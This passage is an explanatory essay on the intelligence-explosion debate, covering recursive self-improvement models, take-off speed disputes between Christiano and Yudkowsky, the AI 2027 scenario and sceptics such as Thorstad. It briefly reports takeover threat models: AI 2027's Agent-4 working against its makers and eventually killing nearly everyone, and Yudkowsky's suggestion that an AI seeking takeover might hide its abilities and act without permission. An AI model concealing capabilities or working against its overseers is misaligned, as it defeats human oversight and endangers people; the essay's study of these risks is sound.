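The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers counted about seven that were outright sceptical, three that were mildly sceptical, four that endorsed a singularity and about eleven that were sympathetic.

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, attacked the third premise by arguing that a series of improvements reaches a limit if each is much smaller than the last. Chalmers answered that he had defined each step as having at least a fixed size, which rules out such a series. This is correct, but McDermott can still doubt that machines will always manage a step of that size. Chalmers agreed that this was the real issue. He had no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible, and he was disappointed that none of the commentators had examined the proportionality thesis. He fell back on the argument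 that evolution is unlikely to have stopped near the highest possible intelligence. That is a good reason to think greater intelligence than ours is possible, but it is not evidence of how hard it would be to achieve.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom questioned the argument from evolution. Observers can exist only where intelligence has evolved, so the fact that it evolved here does not show that it was easy. It may have taken luck that engineers cannot count on repeating. Chalmers accepted that this and similar doubts made the evolutionary argument secondary, and he relied more on the argument from simulating the brain.

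Other objections were easier to answer. The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that can compute things ordinary computers can't. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all fall within the limits of ordinary computation, which leaves plenty of room for something cleverer than Einstein. Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because IQ scores and culture are improving anyway. Chalmers pointed out that three IQ points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human. Several sceptics thought that AI would lack something essential to human intelligence, such as a body or a culture. Chalmers answered that engineers could supply both.

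A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks parodied the argument. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a "superteacher" could train even better teachers and set off a "teaching explosion", yet hardly anyone expects one. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not turn out pupils who are 10 per cent better, and that the pupils' brains set a limit in any case. Machines may escape that limit, because engineers can redesign them in ways that nobody can redesign a pupil. But the first doubt still applies to machines, since a designer that is 10 per cent better may not produce designs that are 10 per cent better.

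### Returns on thinking

Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, offered a way to break this question down in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that people and machines put into improving an AI system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. After the point Bostrom called the "crossover", the system supplies most of it, so optimisation power rises as the system gets better.

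If optimisation power is proportional to intelligence, the pace of growth depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and if it falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows only linearly. Believers in an explosion and their critics can therefore accept the same formula but disagree about how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises.

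Bostrom gave reasons to think that recalcitrance might be low around human level. For example, there might be an "overhang" of computers or written knowledge that a new AI could exploit at once. In a chapter discussion titled *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, one reader objected that AI developers had probably used up both kinds of overhang already and that each could give only a single boost. In this reader's view, the case for a fast take-off must rest on a huge increase in optimisation power.

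Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much smarter an AI would become by using its intelligence to improve its own thinking. He illustrated the possibilities with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1.

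If k for AI is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Returns might be logarithmic, for instance, so that a million units of work yield an improvement worth 20. Reinvesting those 20 units brings the total to 1,000,020, which adds almost nothing to the improvement. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, as one contributor among many. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but himself expected k to be well above 1.

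How fast a chain reaction grows also depends on how long each step takes. In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons took two minutes to double because a small share of them emerged after a delay. With the same k but no delay, they would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, new chips are a slow way to improve because someone has to build factories first, but it can use a better algorithm as soon as it finds one. Yudkowsky therefore expected an explosion to come mainly from better software, at least until the AI was far beyond human ability.

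His main evidence for high returns came from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the improvements do not seem to have become much harder to find. Evolution also worked blindly, under steady selection pressure, and could not use the brains it had made to design the next ones, as an AI could. He also cited the chess program Deep Rybka 3, which was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue while running on a fifth of the computing power.

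The fossil record is weak support for a claim about engineering, because it shows only how hard it was for natural selection to improve an ape's brain. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the same problem need not be equally hard for engineers. He also listed evidence against an explosion. Exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only steady gains in rating, and he suspected that exponentially more scientists had been producing a roughly constant amount of progress each year. He blamed the way science is organised, but critics of the explosion think the problems get harder as researchers solve the easy ones.

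### From one program to a research company

Yudkowsky usually pictured a single AI that rewrites its own code or gets more hardware. This is not easy for the leading systems of the 2020s. A language model is mostly billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody, including the model, can improve it much by reading through them. To make a better one, a company has to think of changes, test them, prepare data and train again, often for months.

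In the current version of the argument, an AI company improves itself as AI takes over the work of its research staff. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, discussed a fast-growing population of artificial AI researchers as early as 1985. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagined hundreds of millions of such researchers compressing a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024).

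This version avoids some of the old objections. In the 2012 symposium, the engineer Igor Aleksander argued that nobody could design a mind greater than the human one without complete knowledge of the human mind. A company that trains networks and keeps whatever works does not need that knowledge. But critics can also challenge the new version on more ordinary grounds, because companies have often seen what happens when they hire more researchers.

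The term "recursive self-improvement" has also become less precise. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies it even to cases where people still do almost all the work. By that definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, though it may never lead to an intelligence explosion. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see the start of Good's feedback loop in today's AI-assisted research, while others think it is closer to the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

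*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, is the most detailed account of how an intelligence explosion could happen inside a company. In it, a fictional American firm called OpenBrain builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. In March 2027 it has 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithms improve only about four times as fast as before, because programming was just one of the bottlenecks. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. The firm runs 300,000 copies of it at fifty times human speed, makes about a year's worth of progress every week, and develops superintelligence within months.

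AI 2027 does not assume that research speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers. Agent-4's copies do as much thinking as 15 million people, but progress is only fifty times as fast because they have to wait for computers to run their experiments. A critic can accept this reasoning and still doubt that an AI that is a superb programmer would become a superb researcher in about six months. The scenario then splits into two endings over something that could stop the explosion. OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4 is working against its makers, and a committee has to decide whether to continue. In one ending it does, and the machines eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the firm shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds from safer models, but superintelligence still arrives, under the control of a small group of people.

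### How far progress could be compressed

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers signed a version of the argument with explicit numbers. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), they included machine learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) describes a loop in which better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI.

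They began by estimating the size of that workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used around 500,000 tokens to do what takes a person a working day. That is enough for the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ, though they allow that the figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that AI reaches expert level and needs no more computing power to run than it does today.

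To see whether the loop speeds up, they used a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where A is the quality of the software, E the amount of research labour, λ how much extra labour helps, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. The equation then becomes X′ = gX^φ, with φ equal to 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r, which is λ divided by β, is above 1.

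Chan and colleagues took average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from earlier estimates for three areas of AI research. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, roughly the present pace. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

The speedup over those 17 months is less dramatic than it sounds, since nine doublings would take 40 months at the present pace. The extreme compression comes afterwards, where the formula is least reliable. Less than two months later, it gives infinite software quality. The authors accept that the model must break down somewhere, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed.

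The answer is also very sensitive to λ and β. If λ exceeded β by 0.1 instead of 0.39, the tenfold speed-up would take about five years. For two of the three research areas, the plausible range for r extends below 1, where progress would slow down. Past data may also overstate r, because companies were rapidly adding computing power at the same time, and some of the gains credited to better software may have come from bigger computers. But the calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when millions of artificial researchers take over from thousands of people.

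The largest assumption is that only research labour limits progress. Chan and colleagues name several other possible limits: computing power for experiments, data, tasks that AI cannot do, and time, since a single training run can last three months or more. They call the evidence on computing power mixed. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, is more hopeful in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, because better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need. But better algorithms also make the largest training runs more efficient, so if experiments have to grow with those runs, the shortage of computing power remains.

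All of this applies only once AI does all of the research. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gave at least a 60 per cent chance that AI research would happen without human involvement by the end of 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is at least as confident. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he expected it by 2030, and that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months.

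Patel changed his mind largely because of mathematics, where AI had solved hundreds of open problems that could be stated precisely and whose solutions could be checked. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answered that AI research hardly needs this. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they value a new concept more than a long list of solved problems. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter, and they can use a trick without understanding why it works. They would therefore gain a great deal from a machine that keeps trying combinations of known ideas. His example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, had persuaded him that people could have invented it two years earlier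 from ideas already in circulation.

This is a good reason to expect AI to be useful in AI research even if it never has a profound idea. But checking is much easier in mathematics. A computer can verify a formal proof conclusively, while the only sure test of a new training method is to train a large model with it. Small experiments take less computing power, but a method that works in a small model may fail in a big one. If small tests predict the results of large ones poorly, somebody has to judge which of a million ideas to test in a large model, and Patel's comparison with mathematics gives little reason to think that AI will be good at that.

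## Sudden or gradual: the dispute over the speed of take-off

People who expect AI to improve AI disagree about how abrupt the result would be. They call the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it the "take-off". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a take-off slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes these definitions alongside a later one by Paul Christiano that uses "slow" quite differently.

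The speed of take-off matters because it affects who can influence the outcome. If take-off is gradual, people can test systems that are slightly below human level, governments have time to react, and no single group is in control. If it is sudden, there is little warning, so any method of controlling the AI has to be ready beforehand, and whoever builds the first system to take off may decide the outcome for everyone.

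### One project or a whole economy

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the speed of take-off on their shared blog. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) summarises the debate. Hanson expected AI to change the world as farming and industry had, with many people inventing and improving many things over decades. Each invention would help with others, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Industrialisation cannot be dated to a single day. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers were building human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own help would quickly carry it to superintelligence. This might take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

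Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether improvements would spread. Hanson expected firms to copy, buy and sell one another's advances, so that a project ahead in one respect would still depend on others for the rest. Yudkowsky expected an AI that improved itself to keep the gains and use them to make more. When the two debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, the motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs.

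AI has not developed quite as either of them imagined. Hanson thought the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. However, the leading systems come from several large companies that hire one another's staff and copy one another's methods, and none has gained a large lead so far. This is closer to Hanson's economy than to a lone project, though it does not show what would happen if one company automated its research first.

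### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a widely used method of training AI on human feedback, took over the gradualist side with an essay in 2018. But he told Alexander that he put the chance of a fast take-off at about one in three.

He argues that before anyone can build an incredibly powerful AI, somebody can probably build a slightly worse one, which would still have an enormous effect. He concludes that the world should already be changing very quickly before the most powerful systems arrive.

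Christiano turned this into a test, under which a take-off is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year doubling begins. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output now takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year means 100 per cent.

"Slow" in this sense is still very fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and AI produces about 1. Total output then goes from 101 to 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400 in successive years. Output first doubles within a single year in the last of these. Over the four years before that, growth in AI output alone almost doubles the economy, and ordinary growth in human output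 completes the doubling. This take-off therefore counts as slow, even though AI goes from a tenth of all output to three quarters of it in three years.

Tom Davidson reached a similar timetable with a more detailed model. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he expects AI to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. The essay compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

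The name "slow take-off" has caused confusion because Christiano expected take-off to be both smoother and later, and readers treated the two as one claim. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth take-off may well come sooner. That is plausible, since AI that is already useful attracts money and helps with the next round of research.

AI Impacts checked whether world output has ever failed Christiano's test and found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years, and it probably also failed the test between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Like the early part of Roodman's series, these figures are really population estimates, so they are weak evidence. But the earlier period includes the beginning of farming, which gradualists like to cite as a precedent. If the figures are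 right, farming was a fast take-off by Christiano's definition, even though it took thousands of years.

### Smooth inputs and abrupt abilities

Yudkowsky replied in a series of online discussions in 2021. He accepted the first step of Christiano's argument, that there is nearly always a forerunner, but rejected the second, because a forerunner with 95 per cent of the design may have less than 10 per cent of the effect. The Wright brothers built earlier machines, but these did not fly at a slightly lower speed. No cryptocurrency released a year before Bitcoin had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Fermi's reactor was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became fully so, but it produced no useful power at that point.

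Test scores can also improve smoothly while what AI systems can do changes abruptly. The forecaster Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT language models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well models predict the next word of a text. The writer Gwern Branwen answered that those scores had not let anyone predict at what point a model would stop being a toy. Yudkowsky agreed, and asked what use a smooth trend is if nobody knows where on it the important abilities appear.

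Christiano thought this was an evasion. He was willing to make gradualist predictions about jobs, revenue or any benchmark then in use, and Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he thought those were the wrong ones. That demand is fair for most purposes, but it is hard to meet for the abilities that worried Yudkowsky most, such as designing a new weapon, because there may be no earlier measurements to extrapolate from.

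Yudkowsky had two further reasons to expect Christiano's test to fail. Regulators might keep useful AI off the market for years, as they can with self-driving cars, but they could not hold back an AI that acted without permission. And an AI that wanted to take over might hide its abilities until it could succeed. In either case, world output would stay near its old trend until shortly before the end, even if the AI's abilities had risen smoothly.

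They had a similar argument about self-improvement. Christiano held that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, so the process will start gradually. Yudkowsky asked how long the mediocre stage would last, and thought it might be a month, or an hour. He again compared the process to a reactor, where k can pass from just below 1 to just above it very quickly.

Alexander sided with Christiano here. Programmers were already using Codex, an OpenAI tool that writes code, so AI was already helping a little with AI research. Yudkowsky's view required a long stretch in which better tools brought almost nothing, followed by a leap, and Alexander saw no particular evidence for that. Evidence since then has supported him. Patel notes that by November 2026, after three months inside Anthropic, the independent evaluator METR could report that AI was speeding up the company's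 research. The mediocre stage has lasted for years, but we can't infer from this how quickly the next stage will pass.

### Apes and people

Both men also argued from human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzees to people. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to mathematics and nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky concluded that many increases in an AI's size might bring modest gains before one brought a sudden, huge gain. The time scale also poses a problem for gradualists. Our ancestors took about seven million of the roughly 500 million years since animals became complex to evolve from something like a chimpanzee into us. The same fraction of the history of AI is about one year, though Alexander called this comparison "very unlikely and forced".

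Christiano admitted that the case was difficult for him. He answered that evolution selected apes for survival in the forest, not for skill at science or technology, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at using tools could go unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales leap overnight. AI companies, by contrast, want useful systems from the start, so they should find such easy improvements early, and usefulness should grow more steadily.

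Yudkowsky accepted that this difference might change the shape of the curve. But he argued that a fairly small number of genetic changes had turned a mind suited to an ape's life into one that could master nuclear physics, even though evolution had not selected for that ability either. So in some designs a small change brings a very wide range of abilities, and AI researchers might come across such a design.

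This shows that such a jump is possible, but one example cannot show how likely it is. Language models also gained breadth early and have gained depth since, whereas a chimpanzee has considerable depth in a narrow range of tasks. Yudkowsky himself noted in 2021 that GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, had a "weirdly shallow" generality and could handle many kinds of writing without much depth. For this kind of AI at least, Christiano's account of why people need not repeat evolution's jump has held up fairly well.

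### Jumps in the history of technology

Both sides could cite examples from past inventions, so AI Impacts tried to count them. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. Katja Grace's team measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. A jump of at least ten years counted as a discontinuity, and one of at least a hundred counted as large. They called a discontinuity "robust" if it was clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend.

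AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* reports 63 events that produced 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power. In 1945, nuclear weapons raised that figure to about 4,500 times. Yet the team found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

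About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied had at least one large, robust jump. This overstates how common such jumps are, because people had suggested many of the cases for looking abrupt. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a separate list of 50 technologies, finds "big" discontinuities in 12, and guesses that about four, and probably fewer, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. So large jumps are unusual, but not rare enough to dismiss the possibility of one.

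Some of the details support Christiano's view. Jumps were more common in secondary features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of overall performance, as one would expect if progress is smoother in the things people are trying hardest to improve. The two AI trends in the study, in chess and image recognition, were also smooth. A chess program stood out for being four years ahead of the trend, and AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that did much to start the current boom, was only a few years ahead in image recognition.

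Other cases show how a smooth trend can produce a jump. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners, and their speed and range improved steadily. But they could not beat ships across the Atlantic until one could fly 1,600 miles without landing. When one did so in 1919, the record speed for the crossing rose about fourfold at once. Intercontinental missiles brought a similar jump in the speed of military delivery in 1957. Grace noted that someone tracking the speed and range of rockets could have predicted that jump.

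Whether something counts as a jump can also depend on which past trend it is compared with. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing along a hyperbolic curve that would reach infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The ship lost money for years, and nobody built a larger one for about four decades.

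### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on, because both expected steady progress for some time and Yudkowsky expected a sudden break only at the end. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school students. Christiano recorded the terms in a 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8 per cent chance that an AI would be good enough for a gold medal by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16 per cent.

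In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given the higher probability, so he won.

The result deserves a little weight. Someone previously undecided between the two forecasters should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on this evidence. But because both had thought the event unlikely, it is clearer evidence that AI was progressing faster than either expected, and weaker evidence that AI progresses in leaps. Google DeepMind's system had finished one point short of gold a year earlier, so on the measure the two men had chosen, a slightly worse version did come first, as Christiano had argued it should.

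### Mathematics as a test case

Later progress in mathematics is a better test because the change was much larger. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version.

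Steady improvement could have produced this apparent leap. A score of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19 on solving a typical problem, and 97.6 per cent means odds of about 41 to 1. If the odds doubled steadily, about every six weeks, a system would go from the first score to the second in 14 months. Its score would pass 50 per cent after about six months and then level off because there was little left to solve. Two scores are not enough to establish that this happened, but a rise from solving almost none of the problems to almost all of them is compatible with a smooth trend, as long as the problems are of roughly similar difficulty.

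Progress on unsolved mathematical problems shows a sharper jump. "Quantifying the mathocalypse", published in December 2026 by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. By AI Impacts' method, this is more than 34 years of progress in half a year, well above the ten years required for a discontinuity.

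The way problems become famous helps to explain this. Mathematicians have already solved the ones they could, so those left are just beyond human reach or further away. An AI slightly below the level of the best mathematicians solves almost none of them. Once it is slightly better, or can work for much longer, many become solvable at about the same time. Because a nearly complete proof doesn't count as a solution, ability could also rise steadily for years without changing the number of problems solved.

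A company can also get a system over the threshold by spending more money on running it. Noam Brown of OpenAI told Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that models do steadily better on reasoning tests the longer they think, and that many copies working together can do the thinking faster. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with 10,000 AI agents that produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Patel estimated that one person would need 4,000 years of full-time work to do as much thinking. A company that can concentrate so much effort on one problem can get sudden results even if its models improve gradually.

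A steep but fairly smooth rise in ability probably crossed a threshold and abruptly changed what mathematicians saw. Christiano can point to the warnings, since AI nearly won Olympiad gold in 2024, won it in 2025 and solved famous problems in 2026. Yudkowsky can answer that nobody could have predicted the date of a particular proof from those earlier results. Hanson's view also has some support, because OpenAI had two rivals in this work. Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, in November, and *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that Google was producing proofs as well.

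AI progress may be about as sudden in mathematics as it gets in any field. Unlike most of what the economy produces, a proof needs no factory, regulatory approval or customers, and a computer can check it.

### The positions in late 2026

For this reason, some people now define take-off by what happens in the physical world. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the AI forecaster Cotra (2026) imagines that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Cotra then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year.

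On the fast view, AI first improves its own software for some months, while physical technology hardly changes. It then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI's self-improvement needs robots, factories and chips as well as software, so the change is more gradual and people see it coming, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who aren't worried about AI expect no take-off at all. They may think human-level AI is close, but they expect it to add half a percentage point to economic growth, or only to keep growth from falling.

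Christiano now thinks superintelligence could come much sooner than he once expected. In November 2026 he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was perhaps one chance in three of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Growth in world output has not yet begun to speed up. If superintelligence arrived that soon and doubled output within a year or so, there would have been no four-year doubling first, and the take-off would be fast by the definition he proposed in 2018. AI's abilities would still have risen through many intermediate stages, but too quickly for those stages to show up in economic output, which is close to what Yudkowsky had predicted.

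Other forecasters brought their dates forward after METR published its report on Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of these changes but warned against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the main expectation. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. He also argued that self-improvement has no single starting moment, but that it is still useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun and people are less and less involved.

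Jane Street decided to return to the question 15 years after the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate. Its announcement, carried with Patel's interview of Brown, listed the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil, Ryan Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla for a panel in San Francisco in October 2026. Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, then discussed their differences in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

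Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about a software intelligence explosion, one driven by better algorithms alone. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, and current weaknesses, such as how much data models need to learn, to disappear fairly quickly. He puts the chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at over 50 per cent, while Erdil puts it at 10 to 20 per cent. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that the loop of AI improving AI would continue through many successive improvements, though he does not claim to have shown that it would not.

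Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are closer than they sound. If no explosion has happened by 2029, that will favour Erdil's judgement over Kokotajlo's by less than two to one, unless Kokotajlo puts the probability of an explosion by then well above 50 per cent. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. The two differ more about the years after 2029. Erdil's median estimate for the automation of all work is 2040.

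Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much the two agreed. Both thought that even Erdil's probability was high enough that a serious plan was needed, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence safe is likely to require a treaty.

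## The case that no Singularity is coming

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is, but both take the possibility seriously. Many philosophers, economists and AI researchers doubt that a Singularity is coming, and they make two separate claims. One is that the loop of AI improving AI will stall, because each round of improvement brings smaller gains than the last or needs more resources. The other is that even a loop that works would change the world slowly, because putting new abilities to use depends on firms, regulators and experiments that cannot be hurried. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. For example, software might improve explosively inside one company while the rest of the economy hardly changed for years.

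### Objections that later results have overtaken

Sceptics have often argued from what AI could not yet do, and such arguments go out of date. The philosopher Dan Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to scepticism, argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that a responsible sceptic can no longer dismiss AI systems as "stochastic parrots" that recombine the text they were trained on, or confidently predict that deep learning is about to stop making progress. Nor should a sceptic assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that machines could never reproduce. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make the "stochastic parrots" view especially hard to defend, because nobody had written those proofs down for a machine to copy.

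Mohamed El Louadi (2025), of the University of Tunis, wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the record up to November 2025 contained "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described. He reported that experiments in self-improvement had brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people had made every major advance in the design of AI systems. He also found no sign that progress was speeding up.

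Within a year, METR had reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of help from AI. El Louadi is still right that no system has kept improving itself without people. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, points out that Anthropic's own chart of the share of its research done by AI still shows 0 per cent at the highest level of automation. Narayanan takes that level to mean full autonomy on a task. But this is the situation in 2026, and a sceptic needs a reason to expect it to last.

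One of El Louadi's figures would have been weak evidence even in 2025. He compared rising research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as systems approach that limit, whether or not research is becoming less productive.

### Thorstad's attack on the growth assumptions

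The philosopher David Thorstad, of Vanderbilt University, makes a case that depends much less on the abilities of current systems. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he denies that we have good reason to expect their intelligence to keep growing fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years, and in one of Bostrom's models it takes less than 18 months.

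Thorstad first argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which believers have not supplied. This is a reasonable reply to the claim he chose, that machines will become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. But some current forecasts claim less. Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. That would be enough to transform the world, and it doesn't depend on explaining what it means for one mind to be a thousand times as intelligent as another. Someone who finds thousandfold growth implausible still needs a separate argument against Patel's forecast.

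Thorstad's next argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Thorstad expects the same in AI. He argues that replacing human researchers with artificial ones would not help much, because the difficulty comes from the remaining problems, not the researchers.

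People who expect a Singularity can accept that ideas become harder to find, and the equation that Chan and colleagues used includes a term for this. But each discovery also improves the software, which lets the same computers run more artificial researchers. Whether discoveries speed up depends on which effect is stronger. The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

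The fishing argument is a stronger objection to Bostrom, who supposed that AI would get easier to improve as it became more capable. He supported this with Moore's law, assuming that roughly constant effort had produced the regular doublings. But Thorstad cites an economic study which found that keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Bostrom's example is therefore evidence that improvement gets harder as a technology advances.

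Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of the work without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole job gets at most ten times faster. The most discussed possible bottleneck is a shortage of computing power for experiments, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls one of the strongest objections to such an explosion.

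This argument rules out infinite speed, but a tenfold speed-up would still be enormous. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) predicts that automated research will produce as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so AI would be improving about six times as fast as it has since then, which is below Thorstad's illustrative limit. To refute Patel, a sceptic would have to show that more than about a sixth of AI research cannot be sped up.

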